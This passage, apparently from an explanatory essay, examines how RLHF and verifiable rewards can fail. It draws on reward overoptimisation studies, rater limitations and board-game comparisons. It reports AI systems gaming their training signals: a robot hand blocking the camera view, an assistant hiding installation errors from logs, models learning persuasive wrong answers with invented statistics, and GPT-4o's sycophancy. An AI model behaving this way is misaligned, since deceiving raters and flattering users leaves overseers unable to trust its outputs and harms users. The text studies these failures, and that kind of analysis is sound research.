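Larger reward models withstood more optimization, and β fell smoothly for both methods as model size increased. In the example above, halving β doubles the peak from 0.8 to 1.6 and allows four times as much KL divergence before the decline begins.

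More data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times did no better than training on them once, but training on 8,000 different comparisons did much better.

The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from this training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method won't suit the other.

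### Stopping early and collecting new labels

A developer who knows true quality will peak can stop training near the peak, which raters can help find by comparing outputs from different stages of training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty made it stop moving sooner. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

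The other common remedy is to keep refitting the reward model to new labels as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If the policy covers a distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by β × d × ln k. At the peak of a single run the gold score is β × d, so covering the same distance in four rounds would multiply it by 1 + ln 4, or about 2.4. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that every round goes as well as the first. Refitting would also leave the losses from random noise unchanged.

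New labels worked less well in *Alignment Tampering* (2026), which used GPT-4.1 in place of human raters. The preference data contained a bias strongly correlated with reply quality, and the first round of training quickly amplified it. Each later round added rankings of replies to 2,560 new prompts. The bias grew about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. By the fifth round it grew more slowly, but reply quality also improved more slowly.

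Removing the separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined direct preference optimisation and similar methods, and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted them too, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

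Some recent work tries to get more out of existing labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's replies may not lead to the best policy, because the policy's replies change during training. Its method repeatedly adjusts the reward model to be accurate on the current policy's replies, without any new labels, and the policy kept improving after standard training had stalled. According to *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), other researchers have built estimates of the reward model's uncertainty into the score, or merged several models into one.

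### How much more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely move for a given number of comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels. They trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used each to choose among up to 8,192 replies to new prompts.

The best gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory gives an intuition for this. A thousand comparisons involve at most 2,000 different replies and provide no information about any other reply. At most, they can identify the best of those 2,000, and the best of a large sample from a bell curve improves very slowly as the sample grows. By this rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain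 by about 41%. The KL divergence that a developer can safely allow grows with the logarithm itself, so it doubles.

The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak scores when the labels were perfect, and about 95% to 96% when the researchers added noise that flipped a third of them. A logarithm fitted nearly as well, and slightly better in some of the noisy tests, so it is less certain that the peak scores follow a square root than that they change slowly.

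The noise in these tests was the kind that cancels out, so the results don't cover mistakes that most raters share. Gao and colleagues call the second gap, between the labels and what people really want, the main limitation of their study.

### A robot hand and a hidden error

Their example of the second gap comes from 2017, when OpenAI used human comparisons to train a simulated robot to grasp a ball. Raters watched from a single camera angle, and the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The reward model had predicted the raters' choices correctly, and more comparisons of the same videos would have reinforced the behavior.

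In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) mathematically model raters who see only part of what happened. In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software while the rater sees only the log. The assistant can redirect error messages away from the log. If the log doesn't mention a package, the assistant may never have tried to install it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error.

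Some invented numbers show how this goes wrong. Suppose an attempt works half the time. A working installation is worth 10 points and no attempt is worth 0. A failure with a visible error costs 2 points, and a failure with a hidden error costs 6, because the user will find it harder to repair. The rater knows all these values but has to guess what a silent log means:

| What the assistant does | True average value | Rater's average score, if they think 10% of silent logs hide a failure | The same, if they think 50% do |
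|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no attempt | 0 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| Tries, and shows any error | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 2 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

The trusting rater rewards the assistant for hiding errors. With these numbers, showing errors is the better strategy only if the rater suspects that more than a third of silent logs hide a failure. This happens even though the rater is careful and knows what matters, and collecting unlimited comparisons would not change the scores.

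Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases like this, assuming that the same events always look the same to the rater. If the policy that looks best to the rater differs from the policy that is best, it has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger. The rater must therefore overestimate it more or underestimate it less. The paper calls the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, because the policy also gives up true value. Neither requires the model to intend anything. In an example of overjustification, a suspicious rater may take a silent log to mean that the assistant did nothing, so the assistant learns to fill the log with details that the user doesn't want.

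Developers can sometimes correct for raters' limited view if they know what the raters saw and how they interpreted it. In four small simulations, standard training chose an inferior policy every time, while training that accounted for the rater's limited view found the best policy in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three successes to luck. In practice, developers would also have to work out what each rater believed about the things they couldn't see.

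### Convincing wrong answers

Raters can also miss an error even with all the evidence in front of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happened before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers.

In the first task, a model read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on their own test cases. In both tasks, raters earned more money for correct judgements.

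The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes in Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters instead. Raters in a pilot study had usually tried two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem. These rewards matched individual raters' verdicts almost as well as the raters matched each other.

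After training, raters approved of more outputs in all three cases, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
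| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it measures how convincing the wrong outputs were. In the first row, raters ended up less accurate than random guessing.

Training had made the models' errors harder to find. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. In one case, made-up statistics persuaded a rater.

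After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so raters relied more on running tests. Wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but some of the later ones passed every test the rater tried. One of these passed only 27% of the full set of tests for its problem, while the program the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58% and was easier to catch.

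### Why approval can rise while quality falls

The formula for the best policy shows how training can produce this pattern. Suppose that half of a model's replies to some question are correct, 40% are wrong and clumsy, and 10% are wrong but persuasive. Raters approve of 60% of the correct replies, 40% of the clumsy ones and 70% of the persuasive ones. If the reward is the share of raters who approve, a smaller KL penalty gives these results:

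| Training | Correct | Wrong and clumsy | Wrong but persuasive | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 10% | 53% |
| β = 0.2 | 62% | 18% | 20% | 58% |
| β = 0.05 | 40% | 1% | 59% | 66% |
| β = 0.02 | 3% | 0% | 97% | 70% |

Light training helps because it mostly removes clumsy replies that the raters can see are wrong. Heavier training replaces correct replies with persuasive wrong ones, but the raters' average approval keeps rising.

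The outcome depends on how often raters approve of the most persuasive wrong replies compared with correct ones. If they approved of 50% of those wrong replies and 60% of correct ones, heavy training would make the model correct nearly every time. If they approved of 60% of both, the share of correct replies would level off at 83%. The word "ceiling" suggests this levelling off, but further training can also leave the model worse than it was at the start once raters can no longer judge the differences that remain.

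This peak is harder to find than the one in Gao and colleagues' experiments. When the reward model's scores diverge from the raters' judgments, developers can show the outputs to the raters and see approval fall. In the table above, approval never falls, so a developer who tracked only approval would pick the last row. Finding the peak requires another measure of quality, such as an answer key.

### Were the raters too rushed?

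One objection to Wen and colleagues' study is that three minutes is too short. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Groups of three to five people with no time limit wrote the answer key, so people who took longer could evidently find the right answers. On programming, the students used about nine of their ten minutes on average. With more time, they would probably have caught more errors.

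The study gives the objection some support. In a separate experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for answers that were actually correct. The models became more accurate, and raters' approval of wrong outputs rose much less than it had before. So better judgements during training should reduce the problem, and giving raters more time is one way to get them.

Haste doesn't fully explain the raters' mistakes, though, because they made more of them after the model was trained, under the same time limit. They weren't trying less hard either. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. Most raters made more errors on the trained model's outputs, with the share ranging from 71% to 90% depending on the task and reward.

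The first reward model for questions is also evidence against the objection, because it learned from people who had been told to do their best without a time limit. Training against it made wrong answers more convincing, by as much as training on Chatbot Arena votes did. But this reward model may not have been given the passage, which a careful person would want to check. The paper lists its inputs as the question, the options, the answer and the argument. If that list is complete, the reward model could not tell a real quotation from an invented one, and some of the damage came from the gap between the reward model and the raters. The paper also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, even though some of the policy's arguments quote from it, so the list may be incomplete.

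Wen and colleagues did not vary how much time or skill their raters had, so their results show that RLHF can make wrong outputs more convincing to reasonably qualified people in a hurry, but not how large the effect would be with careful experts. But hurried judgements are common in practice. Wen and colleagues point out that much of the feedback developers use comes from anonymous members of the public who may spend about a minute on it.

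Extra time helps only if the raters have access to the evidence they need. Replaying the video of the robot hand would not have shown raters whether it was touching the ball. They needed a second camera, and the rater in the software example needed access to the computer itself. In other tasks, raters may need expertise or another AI system that points out errors.

### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users have no time limit when they rate a reply, but they may still like replies that aren't good for them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

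OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. Its reinforcement learning combined several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the reply. The update added a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

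OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the thumbs data. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A user told that a risky plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up before finding out that it isn't.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update had generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which are close to what the new reward signal had trained the model to improve. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely but would not have revealed the problem.

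Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. Their impressions conflicted with favourable results from users, and the company relied on the user results.

Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. It then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also committed to treating problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the trial with users looks good.

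## Board games learned from expert preferences and from results

A board game has a winner, so researchers can train one program on an expert's opinions and another on results, then have them play each other. Andrej Karpathy centered his August 2024 criticism of RLHF on a thought experiment of this kind. A real experiment had taken place in backgammon more than thirty years earlier, though it differed from his in several ways.

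### Karpathy's thought experiment

AlphaGo learned to beat the best human Go players with the help of a reward for winning. In *RLHF is just barely RL*, Karpathy imagined training it with RLHF instead. People would look at pairs of Go positions and say which they preferred. After about 100,000 comparisons, developers would fit a reward model to these judgements, then train the policy to make moves that lead to positions the reward model scores highly.

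Karpathy didn't think this would lead to anything interesting, because people's impression of a position is a poor substitute for its chance of winning. He considered it a much worse problem that the policy would soon find positions that were unlike any in the comparisons but that the reward model happened to score highly. He says the same thing happens to language models, which may start to answer prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model gives that reply a high score. Developers can add such replies to the training data, but the policy then finds others, so they have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

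Only the first reason concerns a ceiling set by the raters, because the policy could exploit the reward model's mistakes even if the world's best players made the comparisons.

Karpathy also wrote that nobody had convincingly shown "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain and at scale. That soon changed, and Willison (2025) dates the change to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model trained with automated checks. By December 2025, Karpathy was calling reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) the "de facto new major stage" of training, in a passage Willison quotes.

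### One player's preferences

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around the board in opposite directions. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start. Each roll allows about 20 legal moves on average, so a program can play by scoring the position after each one and choosing the move with the highest score.

In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (1988), the IBM researcher Gerald Tesauro trained networks to give such scores. He played both sides of 400 games and recorded his moves. Each move produced a set of comparisons that ranked the position he chose above every position he could have chosen instead. He preferred comparisons to scoring each position by hand because experts don't think in absolute scores, and because someone would have had to score even moves no sensible player would consider.

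The design resembles a modern reward model. Two copies of the same network each scored one position, and the prediction depended on which score was higher. This ensured that the network's preferences were never circular, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

The resulting program won 64% of 2,000 games against Gammontool, which Tesauro described as the best commercial program available. It won 42% of 400 games against Tesauro himself, or about 168. If the two were equally strong, luck would rarely have put the program more than 20 wins above or below 200, so it was clearly weaker than its teacher.

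This does not show that the teacher's judgement was the limit, because the program fell short by failing to learn Tesauro's preferences. A perfect copy of him would have won half the games, but in the largest and hardest category of positions, the network chose his move only 65% of the time.

Others took the method much further. According to *Comparison Training for Computer Chinese Chess* (2018), Tesauro used it to tune part of the evaluation function of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Bonanza, a shogi (Japanese chess) program trained this way, won the 2006 world computer championship, and most top shogi programs then adopted the method. These programs also looked many moves ahead, which can expose a bad evaluation before it leads to a bad move. Even so, their success suggests that Karpathy was too pessimistic about what expert preferences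 can contribute to a strong player.

### Learning from the result

Tesauro's later program, TD-Gammon, learned from the results of games it played against itself. Its network estimated the chances of each outcome from a given position, and the program chose the move with the best expected result for the side to move. The network started with random weights, so its first games were aimless and could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in a normal game.

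The learning rule, called temporal difference learning, compares each estimate with the next one. Suppose the network gives White a 60% chance of winning, and one move later gives White 45%. The rule adjusts the network to lower the first estimate and, by smaller amounts, the estimates for earlier positions. In Tesauro's 1992 experiments, each earlier position got 70% of the weight of the one after it. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. Over many games, information about who won spreads backwards from the final positions to the opening. Richard Sutton, who later co-wrote "Welcome to the Era of Experience", published this version of the method in 1988.

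The network's estimates contain errors, as a reward model's do. But if the network overrates some kind of position, the program will steer towards such positions and lose from them, and training on those losses lowers the estimates. Self-play therefore corrects the estimates for positions the program reaches, without human labels.

Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, compared this method with training on expert preferences. Both kinds of network received the same raw description of the board, which recorded where the checkers were and whose turn it was. One kind learned from Tesauro's preferred moves in more than 15,000 positions. The other learned only from self-play, and the best of these networks played 200,000 games over two weeks on an IBM workstation. The results against Gammontool were:

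| Player | Games won |
|---|---|
| Network with random weights | about 1% |
| Human beginner | about 40% |
| Best network trained on expert preferences | 59.4% |
| Decent intermediate human | about 60% |
| Neurogammon | 65% |
| Best network trained by self-play | 66.2% |
| Human expert | about 75% |

Tesauro's earlier program Neurogammon learned from recorded expert games and won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. When the two best networks given only the raw board position played 10,000 games against each other, the one trained by self-play won 55%.

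The networks trained on preferences won less often, but they chose the expert's move more often in a separate set of 500 test positions.

One explanation, according to Tesauro, is that his preferences favoured a quiet style based on blocking the opponent, which led the networks trained on them into complicated positions they could not evaluate properly. The networks trained by self-play preferred running and tactical fights, which they handled well. A learner that copies an expert's plans without the expert's skill can do worse than one that makes simpler plans of its own.

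For the final stage of the game, when both sides are only removing checkers from the board, Tesauro could calculate the best move exactly. At this stage, the networks trained by self-play needed more units to match those trained on his preferences, and did not surpass them. Learning from results had an advantage in the full game, where good moves are much harder to identify.

### How even the contest was

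The networks trained by self-play had far more data than those trained on Tesauro's move preferences. At 50 to 60 moves a game, 200,000 games contain more than 10 million positions, while Tesauro labelled about 15,000. The gap in information was smaller, because a whole game provides only one or two bits by Tesauro's count, while a single choice between 20 moves provides up to 4.3. By that rough measure, self-play provided three to six times as much information. The extra data may explain part of the difference in strength, although getting more data without more human work is also one of the main attractions of an automated reward.

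How the program described the board also mattered. Tesauro's 1988 networks, which used a more detailed description and separate networks for different phases of the game, won 64% against Gammontool. The best 1992 self-play network, using the simpler description, did only about two points better.

A self-play network given only the raw board just equalled Neurogammon, which won half of their 10,000 games. Neurogammon also used handcrafted features, numbers Tesauro had designed to describe things experts look for, such as the strength of a blockade. Self-play surpassed Neurogammon only after Tesauro gave the network the same features. While still in training, that network won 71% of its games against Gammontool. Results were therefore a better training signal than expert preferences when both programs had the features, but the strongest program combined learning from results with human knowledge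 of what to look at.

The experiment also differs from RLHF in ways that probably hurt the preference-trained networks. Tesauro recorded his own moves and did not rate the networks' play. A rater who saw a network get into a complicated blocking game could have given low ratings to the moves that led there, but Tesauro's recorded games contained no such feedback. The preferences also came from one strong player, and the networks might have learned more from a panel of world champions.

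The experiment only weakly tests Karpathy's fear that the policy would exploit the reward model. A program that picks the best of about 20 legal moves has much less room to find strange high-scoring positions than one trained against the score for thousands of steps. Tesauro's results therefore bear mainly on the other claim, that people's preferences are a poor substitute for winning.

Comparisons can also come from game results, so learning from comparisons was not itself the weakness. *DeepChess* (2017) describes a network that learned from pairs of chess positions, one from a game that White won and one from a game that Black won. The network had to predict which position came from White's win, and nobody judged either position.

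### TD-Gammon against the best players

With Neurogammon's features added, the self-play network became TD-Gammon 1.0. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reports three series of games against leading players:

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, late 1991 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | lost by 13 points |
| 2.0, 1992 | top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | lost by 7 points |
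| 2.1, by 1995 | Bill Robertie | 40 | lost by 1 point |

A win is worth one point, or more if the loser is far behind or a player has doubled the stakes. Even if every game had been worth one point, luck alone would typically have moved the total for 40 games by about six points either way. The last two results are therefore consistent with TD-Gammon being somewhat better than its opponents, equal to them, or somewhat worse. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 looked further ahead than version 1.0 and had trained for longer, so the improvement did not come from the learning signal alone.

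Robertie, a former world champion, did not take the lead in the 40-game session until the final game. He judged version 2.1 to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans, and thought it would be the favourite in a long match because it never got tired. Kit Woolsey, another of the world's top players, analysed dozens of its games and said its positional judgement was far better than his own, though he thought people still had an advantage in some technical positions.

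### When the experts agreed and were wrong

TD-Gammon also exposed mistakes that the experts shared. For about 30 years, nearly all of them used the 1 in an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 to move a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point, a play called slotting. This leaves the checker exposed, but if the opponent fails to hit it, the player can quickly build a strong position. In 1992, Robertie published an analysis by TD-Gammon that favoured using the 1 to separate the two rearmost checkers instead. A few top players tried this and had some notable tournament successes. By 1995, according to Tesauro, the slot had almost vanished from tournaments.

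If developers had asked experts in 1985 to compare the two plays, nearly all would have chosen the slot. A policy trained on their choices would have learned to slot, no matter how many experts took part.

The other example comes from the final of the 1988 World Cup, where Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4, which let him make four moves of four spaces each. He used two of them to hit an enemy checker and occupy its point, and the other two to strengthen his blockade. Three world-class commentators, including Robertie, approved. TD-Gammon's preferred play kept the first two moves but used the others to advance a pair of defensive checkers. Experts at the time would have rejected this play because it appeared to give up a better defensive point and a better blocking point. TD-Gammon's analysis rated it almost a tenth of a point better than Sylvester's.

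That analysis used playouts, in which a program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice and averages the results. The playouts matter because TD-Gammon's direct estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, as large as the difference in dispute. The program still uses its estimates to choose moves during a playout, but the score comes from the finished games.

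TD-Gammon played both sides in these playouts, so a weakness in its own play could have favoured the wrong move. Tesauro reports that experts had already found a weaker program's playouts reliable in most ordinary positions. Tournament successes provide some separate evidence on the slot, though players also follow fashion. The case on the 4-4 roll rests on the playouts. But in both cases, players had agreed on a judgement that many later abandoned.

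Experts began to accept the new plays after they saw the playouts. They could recognise better moves, but a glance at the board had not given them the evidence they needed.

### AlphaGo Zero and human Go

AlphaGo's developers made a similar comparison in Go. The version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), learned without human games, starting from the rules and random moves.

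Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before every move in training, the program ran a tree search, using the network to guide 1,600 simulated continuations. The search usually found a better move than the network did alone. The network then learned to predict both the move the search chose and the winner of the game, which made the next search stronger.

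Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture on human games from the KGS Go server. This network correctly predicted 54.3% of the moves in a separate set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days of self-play and 51.3% for a larger version after 40 days. But when the researchers combined each network with tree search, AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within its first 24 hours of training. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

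The self-taught network rediscovered several standard human corner sequences, then shifted to variations that professionals had not known. It learned ladders, which are long chains of threatened captures, much later in its training, although human beginners learn them early.

As in backgammon, the network that matched people's choices more often was the weaker player. But the Go comparison is further from RLHF than Tesauro's, because the human-trained network learned to imitate moves. The KGS games were also played by amateurs, so the network did not learn from the best players available. AlphaGo Zero learned from the moves its search selected as well as from results, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of using results as the reward.

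Search also added a great deal to playing strength. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the 40-day version rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, slightly below the AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015.

Another version, AlphaGo Master, shows that a program that starts from human examples can still surpass human players. It was trained almost the same way as AlphaGo Zero but began by learning from human games, and it beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. A version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days then beat Master 89 games to 11. Master also used handcrafted features, so learning from human games may not be why it lost.

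### Why games suit automated rewards

The rules of a board game determine which moves are legal, what position each one produces and who has won, so a program can practise without a real board or a human opponent. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training. By contrast, Tesauro pointed out that a program learning to trade in a financial market might have only a fixed amount of historical data to learn from.

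The result of a Go game is also the goal, so a policy that wins more often against strong opponents has become better at the game, however ugly its moves look. Training on results therefore avoids the gap between raters' judgments and true quality that Karpathy's first objection describes.

Developers still have to encode the goal correctly and completely. Under the usual human rules, the score of a Go game is not well defined if play stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory. Silver and colleagues therefore trained with a scoring rule that a computer can apply to any final position. TD-Gammon's training left out the doubling cube, which players use to raise the stakes. Tesauro added a formula for it afterwards, and doubling was one of the few areas where Robertie still found errors.

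Tesauro warned that in a game without dice, a self-taught program might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. Backgammon's dice produce varied positions. Go has no dice, so Silver and colleagues added randomness to AlphaGo Zero's choice of moves during training.

Karpathy said the reward in a game like Go takes little compute to evaluate and is "impossible to game". He contrasted such games with summarising an article, telling a joke or answering a vague question about a software installation, none of which ends with a score.

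## Automated rewards for language models

A computer can check the answers to many mathematics problems and test many programs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on the results of such checks, so no rater has to judge each answer. People still choose the problems and usually write the reference answers or the tests. Whether RLVR avoids the limits of human raters therefore depends partly on what those people know and partly on what the model could do before this training.

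### One round of training

Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One round works like this:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same problem, each with its reasoning.
2. A program checks each answer. It may compare the result with a reference answer, run the code on a set of tests, or pass a formal proof to a proof checker.
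3. Each answer earns a reward, typically 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails.
4. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
5. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. The algorithm limits the size of the update and usually applies a KL penalty.

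Suppose the policy writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58. The same calculation for other groups shows that rare successes count for more:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
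|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

If all eight answers in a group are right or all are wrong, the policy learns nothing from the reward. A problem that the policy solves 1% of the time produces eight wrong answers in 92% of groups. Developers therefore need problems close to the model's current ability. In the practical guide *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) recommends giving partial credit when the reward stays at zero.

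GRPO gives the same advantage to every word of an answer. If the model makes a mistake in its reasoning but still reaches the right number, training reinforces the mistake too. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to score individual steps. One of them, Math-Shepherd, has a model continue the solution several times from a given step and scores the step by the fraction of continuations that reach the reference answer, so six out of eight gives 0.75. This method doesn't need people to grade the steps, but it still needs a reference answer for each problem.

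### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn to reason without human examples of reasoning. They argued that a model trained to copy people's reasoning cannot surpass those examples or explore better methods. To create DeepSeek-R1-Zero, they skipped the usual fine-tuning on demonstrations and applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3 Base, which had learned only to continue text.

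The reward had two parts, both set by fixed rules. The model earned one for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests, and the other for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Neither part depended on how the model reasoned.

The DeepSeek team avoided learned reward models for reasoning because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training, which is the overoptimisation problem described earlier. Retraining the reward model would also have taken more computation and complicated the process.

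The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students in which every answer is a number. During training, the model's average score with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Using the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. Both 77.9% and 86.7% were far above the average for human competitors.

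This comparison has limited relevance to the ceiling argument because the competitors played no part in training the model. The reward depended on the knowledge of the people who wrote the reference answers, and they presumably had correct solutions to nearly all their own problems. The experiment shows that a model can become very good at mathematics without raters or worked examples, but it doesn't show that a model can surpass the people who wrote its answer key.

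As training went on, the model wrote longer answers, checked its own work and tried alternative approaches. One intermediate version began to use the word "wait" much more often when it went back over a step. Training did not reward these habits directly. They may already have been present in the text the base model learned from, in which case training only made them more common.

R1-Zero also had faults that its reward did not cover. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore trained another model, R1, in several stages. The table gives its results on AIME, on programming contests from the website Codeforces, and on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges whose replies are better:

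| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| R1 after fine-tuning on conversational reasoning | 59.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| After fine-tuning on a broader mix of examples | 78.1% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
| Final R1, after a second round of reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

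Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the AIME score by 15 points but the AlpacaEval score by only about 6. The final round, which added preference rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, raised AlpacaEval by more than 25 points and AIME by less than 2. Each kind of reward mainly improved what it measured, though the Codeforces rating also rose in the final round.

### What people still supply

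Yang and colleagues sort training methods into five levels by how much human input they need to keep going. At the first level, people supply a standard for every task, such as a preference, a reference answer or a set of tests. At the second, people build their standards into an evaluator that can score many outputs, such as a reward model. The third covers rewards based on other evidence, including the model's confidence, how well its reasoning predicts an existing answer, and what happens when its output is run. At the fourth, the system also generates problems or practice environments for itself. At the fifth, which is still an ideal, the model being trained, its rewards and its tasks develop together while people set the goals and safety limits.

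RLVR with an answer key belongs at the lowest level, alongside human comparisons, because each new problem needs a new answer in the key. Standard RLHF covers the lowest two levels, since its reward model can score replies to new prompts without new human judgements. Adding a new problem to training can therefore take more human work in RLVR than in RLHF, even though a computer does all the scoring in RLVR.

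For the argument about ceilings, it matters more what people have to know. A reference answer exists only if someone has already solved the problem, while a proof checker can accept a proof that nobody has seen:

| Reward | What people supply for a new task | Can it reward a solution nobody knows? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a reference answer | The problem and its answer | A new method, but not a new answer |
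| Passing tests | The task and usually its tests | Yes, if the tests cover what people want |
| Agreement among the model's own answers | The problem | Yes, but it also rewards shared mistakes |
| Acceptance by a proof checker | A formal statement of the theorem | Yes |
| Winning a game | Nothing, once someone has coded the rules | Yes |

Some automated rewards tie the model closely to human work. SWE-RL, which trains models to repair software, scores each repair by its similarity to a stored correct one. A simpler repair that looks different gets a lower score, even though no human rater has judged it.

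Rewarding agreement among a model's answers removes the need for an answer key but brings back the problem of shared mistakes. Suppose the correct answer is 15, but a model answers 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. A method that treats the most common answer as correct rewards 12, and the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues cite work in which this kind of training improved a model at first, but the model then learned to exploit the reward for agreement and its performance collapsed.

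### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Even a perfect check can only reward answers that the model produces, so the starting model may limit RLVR however good the reward is.

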